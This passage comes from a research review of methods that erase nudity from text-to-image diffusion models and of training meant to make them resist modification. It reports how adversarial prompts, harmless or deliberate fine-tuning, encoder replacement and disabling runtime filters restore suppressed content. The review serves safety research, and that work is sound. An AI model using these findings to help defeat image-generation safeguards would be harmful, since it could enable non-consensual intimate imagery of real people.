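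That is only a correlation, but they also tested the explanation directly by adding a penalty for shrinking the spread. The TIFA score rose from 71.6 to 74.5, and the share of nude pictures stayed almost the same. SAGE combines this penalty with another that keeps similar prompts close together. It recovers most of the lost detail, so at least part of the damage from earlier methods was avoidable.

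These tests still use everyday prompts, so they do not measure the losses that would matter most to artists and health educators, such as a reduced ability to produce figure drawings or illustrations for a breastfeeding guide. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that erasure may suppress legitimate art and education and make demographic biases worse. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) shows that a model could still generate pictures of yoga and showering after nudity was erased, which is encouraging, but it gives only a handful of examples.

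Subjects close to the erased one are generally most at risk of damage. Chatthee and colleagues point out that erasing Barack Obama can damage pictures of Will Smith even when most other pictures are fine. They measured this damage for celebrities and artistic styles but not for nudity, because they found no standard set of subjects close to nudity to test. A useful set might include swimming, wrestling, childbirth and skin disease. Until one exists, a developer who claims that erasure spared lawful pictures will have tested mostly subjects further from nudity, which are less likely to be damaged.

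### Newer models

Much of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model that researchers keep using to compare their results with earlier ones. But its training data were unfiltered, and its design differs from that of current generators. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and the FLUX models use transformers that process words and image patches together, so methods written for the older cross-attention layers may not work on them.

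Farashah and colleagues avoid this problem by changing only the text encoder. They used a language model to write 50 sexual prompts and five harmless versions of each, making 250 pairs. They then trained a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the encoded sexual prompts from the harmless ones, while training the encoder to make them indistinguishable. If the encoder succeeds completely, the image network cannot distinguish them either, and generates nudity equally often for both. This reasoning applies only to prompts like those in the training pairs, so they also tested the method on adversarial prompts.

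On Stable Diffusion 1.4, TEA took five seconds to train and cut the average success rate of adversarial prompts from 92.6% to 1.1%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, it cut the rate from 42.8% to 7.5%. DES cut the rate by 99% on the older model, to 1.2%, but by only 42% on the newer one, to 24.9%. A good result on the older model is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a current one.

The encoder that Farashah and colleagues trained for Stable Diffusion 3.5 also made FLUX.1-dev safer without further training. UnHype works on FLUX models too, as does the method by Chatthee and colleagues, though they took most of their measurements on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

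Changing only the encoder has a serious weakness in open-weight models, because the encoder is a separate component that users can replace, and the image network can still draw everything it could before. Chatthee and colleagues exclude methods that rely on removable parts from their comparison for much the same reason. Farashah and colleagues tested against people who search for prompts that bring back the suppressed content, but leave resistance to relearning as an open problem. Methods that change the image network are harder to remove, but *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) found that several of them can also fail when someone trains the model further.

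### When the user supplies a photograph

When a model edits a photograph, an innocuous instruction may be enough to produce a nude picture, because the unwanted content can come from the photograph. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined this in FLUX.1-dev, which generates pictures from text, and FLUX.1 Kontext, which edits them. The prompt had most of its influence in about the first three steps of generating a picture from text. During editing, the original picture remained the main influence through most of the process.

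They then tested erasure methods on both models with 1,039 adversarial prompts. The table gives the number of nude pictures that NudeNet found. For the editing test, they generated nude pictures from these prompts and then instructed the editor to change them.

| Method | From text | From a nude picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 449 | 402 |
| ESD | 193 | 397 |
| UCE | 239 | 397 |
| DES | 242 | 390 |
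| EraseAnything | 265 | 400 |
| UVR | 97 | 151 |

The four established methods, including EraseAnything, which was designed for FLUX, cut nudity by 41% to 57% when the model generated images from text, but made almost no difference when it edited images. On I2P's sexual prompts, nude results fell from 175 to between 94 and 115, so more than half remained.

UVR, Yang and colleagues' own method, compares each patch of the image with stored examples of nudity during the early steps of generation. Where it finds a match, it weakens the influence of the prompt and the original photograph on that patch and adds some noise. This worked much better than the other methods, but UVR runs as extra code during generation and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A company can use it on its own servers, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can switch it off, as users could with the classifier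 that came with Stable Diffusion 1.

The experiment also differs from the usual way of making NCII. The input pictures were already nude, so an editor could fail the test by leaving the body as it was. An undressing tool starts with a clothed person and has to generate the body. Erasure might work better there because the photograph contains no nudity to copy. It might also fail, because the tool doesn't need a forbidden word in the prompt. A developer could test this by giving the editor clothed pictures of synthetic adults and counting how often it undresses them.

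VisualErase is more promising for such editors because it changes the image network and does not depend on words. But Xiang and colleagues tested it only on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and only for generating pictures, so it is unknown whether it would stop a current editor from undressing someone in a photo.

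## How later fine-tuning brings suppressed content back

Relearning is the return of suppressed content through later fine-tuning. Someone can generally restore the content by fine-tuning the model on examples of it. Fine-tuning on unrelated images, such as pictures of a pet, can sometimes restore it too, so developers also need to test for accidental relearning.

### Four pictures of a dog

*Erased but Recoverable* used seven methods to erase guns from copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, then taught each copy to draw a particular dog from four pictures. After training with DreamBooth, a popular way to add a new subject, the copy treated with ESD, one of the erasure methods, drew a gun for 24% of the gun prompts, up from 2%. The rate rose from zero to 14% for Co-Erasing, which uses pictures as well as words to erase a concept.

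The rates for ordinary gun prompts are all multiples of 2%, which suggests the researchers used about 50 prompts. One more image containing a gun would then raise a rate by 2 points, so the jump for ESD is meaningful, but a gap of a few points between two methods is not.

Nudity was harder to erase in the first place. The table gives the percentage of prompts that produced nudity before and after DreamBooth training on the dog. The adversarial prompts came from software that searches for ways to get around the erasure.

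| Method | Ordinary prompts, before | Ordinary prompts, after | Adversarial prompts, before | Adversarial prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | 52% | 83% | 94% | 95% |
| ESD | 44% | 50% | 76% | 91% |
| UCE | 28% | 54% | 86% | 89% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% | 30% | 12% | 77% |
| ResAlign | 12% | 14% | 38% | 38% |
| SHACE | 2% | 6% | 14% | 26% |

Co-Erasing would have done very well in a test at release, but after fine-tuning on four dog pictures, it failed on most adversarial prompts. Two other methods held up much better: ResAlign, whose erasure process accounts for later fine-tuning, and SHACE, which was developed by the researchers who ran the comparison.

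The detector counted bare feet, armpits and bellies as nudity, so these rates overstate how many pictures were explicit. Fine-tuning doesn't always raise the rate. When the researchers added the dog with a different method, Custom Diffusion, ESD's rate on ordinary prompts fell from 44% to 34%.

### Celebrities and cartoons

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues had already described the same effect, which they call concept resurgence, in *Unstable Unlearning* (2024). In one experiment they erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then fine-tuned the model on pictures of ten others. When ESD was used for the erasure, software recognised the erased celebrities in 14% of the model's pictures before the fine-tuning and 95% afterwards. The rate rose from 4% to 39% for MACE and from zero to 69% for a method called EraseDiff. It barely changed for UCE, from 0.1% to 0.4%.

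These increases may have been so large partly because pictures of other celebrities are closer to the erased content than a dog is to a gun. But *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) cites a study by George and colleagues in which fine-tuning on arbitrary concepts revived erased content for every method they examined.

Erased content can even appear when nobody asks for it. Suriyakumar and colleagues erased cars and several other objects from a model, then fine-tuned it on unrelated objects. Afterwards, a prompt for an aeroplane produced a car. They did not test nudity, but a similar failure could give an illustrator a nude image in response to an innocent prompt.

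In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether nudity returned after fine-tuning. They took versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which nudity had been erased and fine-tuned them on three sets of cartoon-style pictures, after checking by hand that none showed overt nudity. One set showed mainly cartoon creatures, another showed cartoon characters, and the third contained drawings near the boundary between safe and unsafe. The table gives the percentage of generated pictures with exposed body parts, averaged over explicit and subtler prompts.

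| Method | Before | After creatures | After characters | After borderline drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 11.5% | 17.8% | 24.3% | 40.0% |
| SDD | 4.3% | 14.8% | 21.8% | 37.8% |

The unaltered model's rate was 56.5%, so fine-tuning on the borderline drawings undid most of the erasure. SDD had suppressed nudity more thoroughly than ESD, but after fine-tuning their rates were almost equal.

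Nudity also returned before the model had learned the cartoon style. An assessor who tests a model only at the end of a long fine-tuning run may therefore miss the point when it produces the most nudity.

### Which methods last longest

Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) use the term "unintentional attacker" in *SPQR* for a person who weakens a model's restrictions by accident. Their benchmark scores an erased model on safety, how well its pictures match their prompts, image quality, and robustness, or how well its safety survives harmless fine-tuning. They tested eleven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table gives robustness scores for seven of them after the whole image network was fine-tuned. Higher scores mean that more of the safety survived.

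| Method | Everyday photographs | Captions in other languages | Art and medical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.980 | 0.740 | 0.855 |
| UCE | 0.942 | 0.571 | 0.846 |
| ESD | 0.684 | 0.291 | 0.652 |
| MACE | 0.657 | 0.756 | 0.819 |
| STEREO | 0.383 | 0.340 | 0.826 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.159 | 0.138 | 0.292 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.149 | 0.259 | 0.335 |

These scores are useful for ranking methods but hard to interpret individually. Alam and colleagues define robustness as

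$$R = \frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the rise in harmful output on a scale from 0 to 100. With this formula, a model that did not change at all would score 0.5. Another method, SalUn, started with a harmfulness of only 0.2, so even a fall to zero could not have raised its score above 0.55, yet its score for everyday photographs is 0.726. The published formula therefore does not seem to be the one that produced the scores. They would make sense if the numerator were 2, so that an unchanged model scored 1. In that case AdvUnlearn's score of 0.159 would correspond to a rise of only about 2.4 points in harmful output.

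The ranking still shows that a good result at release is weak evidence that an erasure will last. AdvUnlearn left the fewest nude pictures in the tests by Yousaf and colleagues, but it is near the bottom in this ranking.

UCE's high rank is consistent with its success in erasing celebrities, but it is less reassuring about nudity, which nearly doubled on ordinary prompts in the dog experiment. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that UCE works best on concepts tied to particular words, such as a person's name, and nudity isn't tied to any one word. A method can also look stable because it suppressed little in the first place. When the same researchers used UCE to erase hate, violence, self-harm and harassment together, 65% of pictures were unsafe before fine-tuning and 67% after.

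The problem also occurs in FLUX, a newer model. After training on everyday photographs, ESD scored 0.682 and UCE 0.910, close to their scores on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

A user may not notice that fine-tuning has weakened the restriction. In all eleven cases, fine-tuning improved the standard measure of image quality, so the model would have seemed better. Someone who does find the problem can repeat the erasure. In a small trial, this restored 86% of the original safety level for RECE, 81% for ESD and 60% for Forget-Me-Not. Repeating the erasure requires knowing that the model once had a restriction and how to apply it again, so it would help if developers who publish an erased model also published the erasure code.

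### Why harmless training undoes erasure

Suriyakumar and colleagues give a geometric explanation, based on a linear model far simpler than a real image generator. Each fine-tuning step moves the weights in some direction, and only a step at exactly right angles to the erased directions preserves the erasure. At an angle of 80 degrees, about 17% of the step still falls along an erased direction, since $\cos 80^\circ \approx 0.17$. Some overlap is likely because training pictures nearly always share something with the erased content, such as skin, outlines or lighting. Even a small overlap can have a large effect, because the weights move further in directions where the training pictures vary little.

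Overlap alone doesn't explain why fine-tuning so often restores the old content instead of suppressing it further. Kim and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning first moves the weights back towards their original state. This is plausible because erasure makes a model worse at predicting noise in some pictures, and ordinary training trains it to predict noise well.

Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning can teach a model to reverse an earlier erasure. In one experiment, researchers stored the erasure of nudity in one adapter and the training on cartoons in another. When they subtracted the cartoon adapter from the original model, the model produced less nudity. The adapter had apparently learned the reverse of the erasure along with the cartoon style.

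Their remedy is to detach the erasure adapter during fine-tuning and reattach it afterwards, to keep the new training from undoing the erasure. For ESD, this reduced the average rate of exposed body parts after fine-tuning from 17.1% to 6.1%. This method suits a company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers, but with an open-weight model, anyone could leave the adapter off.

*Erased but Recoverable* looks for the cause in particular parts of the network. Attention layers divide their work among parallel units called heads. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on harmless subjects, such as a cat and a backpack, and recorded how each head's output changed. To compare the main directions of a head's output before and after training, they used

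$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\lVert U_0^\top U \rVert_F^2}{r}$$

where $U_0$ and $U$ contain the $r$ main directions before and after. The similarity is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same space and 0 if they are at right angles. The researchers also measured the change in the output's average size, $m$, as $|\log(m/m_0)|$, which treats doubling and halving as equally large changes. A head counts as stable if its directions and size change little across all the training runs.

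When researchers fine-tuned models that had a concept erased, the outputs of the 30 most stable heads ended up closer to the original model's than those of other heads did. An erasure written into the stable heads would therefore tend to fade. SHACE (Stable-Head-Aware Concept Erasure) leaves those 30 heads untouched, so the erasure has to change other parts of the network. After a model with guns erased by SHACE was fine-tuned on dogs, guns appeared for 6% of prompts, up from zero. When the same method was run without protecting any heads, the rate rose from zero to 34%.

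Protecting some heads clearly helped, but the choice of heads mattered less than the explanation implies. The table shows the percentage of gun prompts that succeeded before and after training on dogs.

| Heads left untouched | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 34% | 4% → 44% |
| 30 most stable (SHACE) | 0% → 6% | 10% → 16% |
| 30 at random | 2% → 4% | 34% → 42% |
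| 30 least stable | 0% → 4% | 28% → 38% |

On ordinary prompts, protecting random heads or the least stable ones worked as well as SHACE. SHACE did much better on adversarial prompts, but it had most of that lead before fine-tuning, and the increases after fine-tuning were similar across the three choices of heads, at 6, 8 and 10 points. Choosing the stable heads therefore seems to have strengthened the initial erasure more than it helped the erasure last. Leaving any 30 heads alone may limit the damage that later training repairs.

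The model altered with SHACE learned the dog about as well as the unaltered model did, so SHACE did not achieve this by making the model hard to train. Tripling the training length raised the gun rate only from 6% to 8%. But the researchers tested SHACE only on three versions of Stable Diffusion, and each new model needs its own search for stable heads. They also acknowledge that neither SHACE nor existing methods of its kind can guarantee protection against someone who deliberately trains on the erased concept.

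### Hidden or never learned

If a model starts drawing guns again after fine-tuning on four pictures of a dog, the erasure must have left much of its information about guns in place, because the dog pictures contain none. A model that has never learned a subject needs to train on pictures of it before it can draw it, as Stable Diffusion did with the Pokémon Sprigatito.

Kim and colleagues found that fine-tuning brought out a harmless hidden ability in FLUX.1, drawing artists' signatures. When prompts called for a signature, the model drew one in only 3% of pictures before fine-tuning, and in 25% after fine-tuning on cartoons that contained no signatures. The same kind of training also led it to draw more undressed figures.

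*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between avoiding a concept and destroying it. A model that avoids a concept steers away from it when a prompt asks for it but could still generate it, whereas a model in which the concept has been destroyed can only generate something similar. To find out which had happened, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues erased ten kinds of object and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried several ways of bringing them back without further training.

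The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept. For the third column, software searched for an input that would bring the concept back. For the fourth, the original model carried out the first fifth of the steps and the model with the concept erased finished the picture. The last column instead shows how often the classifier recognised unrelated concepts that the model should still be able to draw.

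| Method | Ordinary prompt | Optimised input | Picture begun by the original model | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

UCE and RECE left the most hidden knowledge of the erased concept in the model, although they best survived fine-tuning on everyday photographs in the tests by Alam and colleagues. An erasure can therefore survive harmless fine-tuning without having removed much of that knowledge. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at generating pictures of the concept, came closest to destroying the knowledge, but it also did the most damage to unrelated concepts, followed closely by STEREO.

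STEREO's results show why an assessor needs more than one test. STEREO resisted optimised inputs well, but the erased concept returned about a fifth of the time when the original model, before erasure, had begun the picture. This matters for photo editing, which also starts from a picture.

An optimised input is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it may seem, because a long enough search might find a way to describe a church, as walls and a spire, to a model that had never seen one. A fair comparison would include a model trained without any pictures of churches. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) instead looks for starting noise from which an erased model can reproduce a picture of the erased concept. Across many erasure methods and kinds of content, it finds noise that produces good reproductions and is fairly likely to occur by chance. It concludes that earlier methods "did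 not truly erase concepts".

Filtering the training data comes closer than erasure to ensuring that a model never learns a subject, but the filtered model that Friedrich and colleagues trained also became less safe after harmless fine-tuning. Researchers could measure how much safer filtering is than erasure by fine-tuning a filtered model and an erased one on the same four dog pictures and counting the nude images each then produces.

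## Training a model to resist modification

Unlike erasure methods such as ESD, tamper-resistant training, which many papers call immunization, also prepares a model for changes users may make after its release. In the usual version, the developer runs a short trial fine-tune, measures how much of the harmful content comes back, and adjusts the weights so that the same fine-tune would restore less of it. The developer repeats this many times before releasing the model.

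It is easy to make a model hard to train, but difficult to make it resist only harmful training without damaging its other uses. The published model must still draw ordinary pictures well, and an illustrator must still be able to teach it to paint watercolours, because much of an open-weight model's value comes from the freedom to adapt it.

### Two nested optimizations

Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, introduced this approach for image generators. They borrowed from meta-learning, in which researchers look for starting weights that let a model pick up new tasks quickly. IMMA looks for starting weights from which a model learns one chosen subject badly. In simplified notation, it solves

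$$\max_{\theta}\; L(x_1;\theta,\phi^*) \quad\text{where}\quad \phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\, L(x_2;\theta,\phi)$$

Here $L$ is the usual error in predicting noise, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are separate batches of pictures of the harmful subject. In the inner problem, on the right, the user trains the weights $\phi$ (an adapter, for instance) to make the error as small as possible. In the outer problem, the developer changes the released weights $\theta$ so that the error stays large even after the user's best attempt.

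Solving the inner problem fully for every adjustment would take far too long, so IMMA takes one fine-tuning step per round and carries the result over to the next. Zheng and Yeh also tried leaving out the inner problem and only raising the error on the harmful subject. The resulting model produced poor pictures when they taught it something harmless.

Their main experiment used copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which ESD had erased one of ten objects, such as a parachute. They immunized each copy with 20 pictures of the object and tried to restore it with an adapter trained on 20 other pictures. After three passes through the pictures, a classifier recognised the object in 45.5% of images from the unprotected copies and 2.2% of images from the immunized ones. The rate before fine-tuning was 1.3%.

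The results for harmless objects were much worse. Immunization reduced the classifier's success on the other nine objects from 70.6% to 49.3%, before anyone had fine-tuned the model. The worst case was immunizing against garbage trucks, which reduced success on the other objects from 63.8% to 25.5%. Few developers would accept losses this large in a general-purpose model.

Zheng and Yeh also tested IMMA on a version of Stable Diffusion from which nudity had been erased, using 50 pictures to immunize the model and another 50 to fine-tune it. After fine-tuning, the immunized model produced about 80% less nudity than the original Stable Diffusion, compared with about 60% less without immunization. IMMA therefore halved the nudity that remained, a smaller benefit than it gave for objects.

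The IMMA paper also tested whether immunization could stop people from adding a new subject to a model, as someone does when teaching it a classmate's face. The protection was weak against DreamBooth, and the immunized model learned two of the ten test objects better than the unprotected one. Even a stronger version would be of little use here, because the developer would need pictures of every possible victim in advance. Immunization makes more sense for nudity, which the developer can target without knowing who the victims will be.

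### Scrambling the inner layers

Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, tried to avoid IMMA's damage to harmless content. GIFT doesn't simulate the harmful fine-tune at all. It alternates between two kinds of training step, and the first kind preserves safe content by reducing the ordinary error on safe pictures $x_s$ with captions $c_s$:

$$L_{\text{safe}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\epsilon(x_s,c_s,t)-\epsilon\rVert^2$$

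The second kind works on harmful pictures $x_h$ and reduces

$$L_{\text{harm}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat\epsilon(x_h,c_h,t)-\epsilon\rVert^2 \;+\; \beta\sum_j \text{MSE}(z_j, n_j)$$

Because of its minus sign, the first term raises the error on harmful pictures. In the second term, $z_j$ is the output of the network's layer $j$ for a harmful picture, $n_j$ is random noise with the same mean and spread, and MSE is the average squared difference between them. Training therefore pushes the inner layers' outputs for harmful pictures toward uninformative noise. Matching the mean and spread keeps the weights from drifting too far from their original values.

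The second term is necessary because a network can predict the noise in a picture badly while still holding all the information needed to predict it well. Suppose the true noise at some point is 1, and the last layer reverses the sign of a perfect prediction, giving −1. The squared error is 4, whereas a network that had no information about the picture and always predicted 0 would have a squared error of only 1. The first network's larger error suggests that it has lost more information, but fine-tuning can restore its accuracy just by undoing the reversal.

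Abdalla and colleagues make the same point with a result from information theory. If $x$ is the harmful input, $z$ an inner layer's output and $y$ the final output, then

$$I(x;z) \ge I(x;y)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Raising the error reduces the right-hand side, which can leave the left-hand side as large as before. Reducing the left-hand side also limits the right-hand side.

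The GIFT paper tested the method on sexual content using 40 pornographic pictures, divided into two sets of 20. It used one set to immunize Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the other to fine-tune it, and checked the results after 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps. A model from which ESD had erased sexual content soon produced explicit pictures again. IMMA prevented this but left the model poor at learning harmless subjects. The model treated with GIFT produced noise or failed pictures in response to sexual prompts and could still learn a harmless subject. The paper gives sample pictures but no detector counts, so how often GIFT failed is unknown.

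Their tests on art styles show more clearly how the protection wears off. They generated 40 pictures in each of ten styles and again split them in half. ESD's model had relearned Van Gogh's style by step 100. GIFT prevented this until about step 600, after which the model began to produce near-copies of its training pictures, even when the prompt asked for a painting of a cat.

Abdalla and colleagues count this as a success because the model had not learned to apply the style to new subjects. That distinction would matter for NCII too, since a user who gets back only the pictures they started with has gained nothing. Still, by step 600 the model had learned something it could not learn before, and a different training set might have led it to learn more.

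Training the immunized model for another 1,000 steps on a harmless prompt about a barn and mountains improved its harmless pictures and also strengthened its resistance to sexual content. The stronger resistance is hard to explain, because training on harmless material usually weakens a restriction.

### Making the first steps slow or costly

For simple linear models, *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) explains why fine-tuning can be fast on one dataset and slow on another. Training slows when the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others, because a step small enough for the sharpest direction barely moves the weights along the flattest one. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest is the condition number, $\kappa$. If the largest curvature sets the step size, the error in the flattest direction shrinks by a factor of $1-1/\kappa$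 at each step. Cutting that error to a tenth takes 22 steps when $\kappa$ is 10 and about 2,300 when $\kappa$ is 1,000.

An immunized model should have a high condition number for harmful data and a low one for everything else. In a linear model, whether this is possible depends on the angle between the main directions of the two datasets. Nude pictures and ordinary pictures of people presumably share many of these directions, which would help explain why immunization so often damages harmless abilities.

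*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) argues that a high condition number is not enough. If the loss is steep near the released weights, the first few training steps can still restore much of the harmful ability, even if the rest returns slowly. The paper therefore also aims to leave the model on a plateau where the harmful loss is nearly flat in every direction. It mainly concerns language models.

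Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, had already combined flatness with another idea for image generators. They reasoned that a model relearns nudity easily because it still knows related harmless things, such as skin. Their method, meta-unlearning, tries to make those related abilities deteriorate whenever someone trains the model on nudity, so that the training undermines itself. For one simulated fine-tuning step of size $\tau$, the developer minimises approximately

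$$-L_h + \tau\,\lVert g_h\rVert^2 + \tau\zeta\; g_h\cdot g_s$$

Here $L_h$ is the error on harmful pictures, and $g_h$ and $g_s$ are the gradients of the error on harmful and safe pictures. The first term raises the harmful error. The second shrinks $g_h$, which slows the start of relearning. The third favours an angle of more than 90 degrees between the two gradients, so that a step that makes the model better at nudity makes it worse at safe pictures. $\zeta$ sets the weight of the third term.

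Gao and colleagues added meta-unlearning to several erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the models on nude or harmless pictures from a different generator. The table gives the percentage of test pictures that contained nudity, which was 97% for the unaltered model.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | 50 harmful steps | 300 harmful steps | 300 harmless steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
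| ESD | 6% | 19% | 35% | 15% |
| ESD with meta-unlearning | 0% | 8% | 26% | 4% |
| SDD | 1% | 33% | 54% | 18% |
| SDD with meta-unlearning | 0% | 20% | 49% | 8% |
| UCE | 17% | 37% | 37% | 27% |
| UCE with meta-unlearning | 1% | 25% | 25% | 4% |
| RECE | 5% | 16% | 23% | 8% |
| RECE with meta-unlearning | 4% | 7% | 13% | 6% |

The exact scores are all multiples of 1/142, which suggests 142 test prompts, so a gap of two or three points is only a few pictures. Meta-unlearning did well against harmless fine-tuning. It also delayed deliberate relearning, but with SDD the benefit shrank from 13 points at step 50 to about 6 at step 300. Across all the methods and both harmful training sets, 13% to 49% of pictures contained nudity after 300 steps with meta-unlearning, compared with 23% to 60% without it. A user who wants one nude picture would need only a few more tries.

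The self-destruction was partly temporary. When Gao and colleagues trained a protected model on nude pictures and prompted it for a "woman", the picture it produced after one training step had no human features. Over the next 11 steps, recognizable women returned, though the quality stayed low. Before fine-tuning, the protection had little effect on ordinary picture quality, with FID rising from 16.0 to 17.0 for ESD and from 17.6 to 19.2 for UCE. Gao and colleagues also applied the method to SDXL, a larger model, but present only sample pictures from it.

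### Training over many simulated fine-tunes

A developer who simulates only one kind of fine-tune may get a model that resists only that kind. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, designed ResAlign to avoid this. At each round, ResAlign picks the training pictures, the length of the fine-tune and the training method at random from a range of options. It then minimises

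$$L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) + \alpha R(\theta) + \beta\,\big[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{FT}}) - L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\big]$$

The first term is low when the released model is bad at generating harmful images. $R$ measures how far its responses to harmless prompts have moved from the original model's. The bracketed expression measures how much of the harmful ability a simulated fine-tune restores, where $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ are the weights after that fine-tune.

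To reduce the bracket, the developer must know how a change in the released weights would affect the fine-tuned ones. Tracing this through every step needs so much memory that a single high-end processor could manage only three steps. IMMA avoids the problem by assuming that any change the developer makes survives fine-tuning in full. ResAlign instead treats fine-tuning as a compromise between learning the new pictures and staying near the starting point:

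$$\theta_{\text{FT}} = \arg\min_{\theta'}\; L_{\text{FT}}(\theta') + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \theta'-\theta\rVert^2$$

A case with one weight shows what this adds. If the new pictures favour the value $m$ and their loss has curvature $h$, the solution is

$$\theta_{\text{FT}} = \frac{\theta + h\,m}{1+h}$$

The developer's value counts for 10% of the result when $h = 9$ and 91% when $h = 0.1$. In the first case, fine-tuning will overwrite most of any protection stored there. ResAlign can therefore put the suppression where later training is unlikely to overwrite it. Replacing this calculation with the simpler assumption raised the rate of nudity after one harmless fine-tune from 7% to 16%.

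Varying the simulations mattered at least as much. In a test on another set of harmless pictures, the calculation alone reduced nudity after fine-tuning from 22.7% to 18.3%. Varying the simulated training data reduced it to 3.2%, and also varying the training method and length reduced it to 1.9%.

Li, Gu and colleagues compared ResAlign with earlier methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using I2P's 931 sexual prompts and NudeNet. They fine-tuned each model for 200 steps on one of two harmless collections. The first contained pictures of people and art styles that its publisher had checked for harmful content, and the second contained pictures that Stable Diffusion users had generated. The unaltered model produced nudity for 36% of the prompts.

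| Method | Before fine-tuning | After checked pictures | After users' pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGen | 12.0% | 31.5% | 33.4% |
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% |
| Meta-unlearning | not given | 11.3% | 15.2% |
| IMMA | not given | 7.5% | 13.2% |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% |

Harmless training undid nearly all of the protection from SafeGen, which teaches a model to blur sexual pictures. On the second collection, it also undid most of AdvUnlearn's protection. ResAlign lost far less. Its advantage on the users' pictures may be somewhat inflated, because its simulated fine-tunes used different pictures from the same large collection. But the SHACE researchers, who had no stake in ResAlign, also found that its protection held up well after training on the dog.

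The test of harmless training most relevant to NCII involved faces. After learning a particular person's face, ResAlign's model produced nudity for 0.5% of the prompts, compared with 32% for the unaltered model given the same training. It learned the faces almost as well as the unaltered model did. However, the prompts came from I2P and were not requests for images of the person whose face the model had just learned.

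Deliberate relearning was much harder to prevent. ResAlign stayed safer than the other methods when Li, Gu and colleagues mixed explicit pictures into the training data, but its rate of unsafe output rose to about 24%, two-thirds of the unaltered model's rate, when they used only explicit pictures. They think perfect resistance to harmful data is probably impossible because diffusion models are so good at learning new subjects from a few examples, and can relearn a removed subject the same way.

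Their theory also fits accidental changes better than deliberate attacks. They show that if fine-tuning shifts the weights slightly and in random directions, minimising the bracketed term leads to a region where the harmful loss is flat on average. Training on watercolours might roughly meet that condition, but training on nude pictures does not, because it moves the weights in whichever direction restores nudity fastest.

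ResAlign's side effects would bother some lawful users. A model trained with it can refuse harmless requests that resemble sexual ones, and its failed pictures may show wavy mosaics or bodies with muscle-like distortions, which would be a problem for anyone illustrating anatomy. Combining ResAlign with ESD's gentler erasure target gives more natural pictures but less protection. Nudity is then at 6% before fine-tuning and 12% after fine-tuning on the users' pictures.

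### When the real fine-tune differs

All of these methods depend on a guess about how users will fine-tune the model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, tested what happens when the guess is wrong. They tried to teach models protected by published immunization methods the content those methods were meant to block, varying one fine-tuning condition at a time. In the image-generation tests, the model was Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the blocked content was artists' styles.

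They scored protection by comparing how closely the pictures resembled the blocked style after fine-tuning, with and without immunization:

$$\text{protection} = \frac{U_{\text{original}} - U_{\text{immunized}}}{U_{\text{original}}} \times 100$$

$U$ is the resemblance after fine-tuning. A score of zero means immunization made no difference, and a negative score means the immunized model learned the style better than the original did. The table gives average scores for fine-tunes like the simulated one and for one of the mismatched conditions. CLAMP is a newer method designed to remain effective over long fine-tunes, and MIMA extends IMMA's approach to several subjects at once.

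| Method | Fine-tune as simulated | A different fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| IMMA | 20.0 | 3.5 |
| CLAMP | 29.5 | 9.2 |
| MIMA | 20.8 | −5.3 |

Even the matched scores are modest, though they don't directly measure how much of a style a person would recognise. Most of the protection disappeared under the mismatch, and other changes weakened it by varying amounts. IMMA remained vulnerable to a particular change even when the developer had included it in the simulation.

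This is strong evidence against relying on a test that repeats the conditions of the defence. It is weaker evidence about nudity, because a painter's style may be easier or harder to restore than a subject as varied as the human body. Li, Wang and colleagues did not test GIFT, which doesn't simulate a fine-tune, or ResAlign, which simulates many. ResAlign's wider range of simulations is a sensible response to the problem they describe. Its developers tried two strategies designed to get around the defence, and neither worked much better than ordinary fine-tuning, but a test by people who had not designed ResAlign would be more convincing.

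### Old models and short tests

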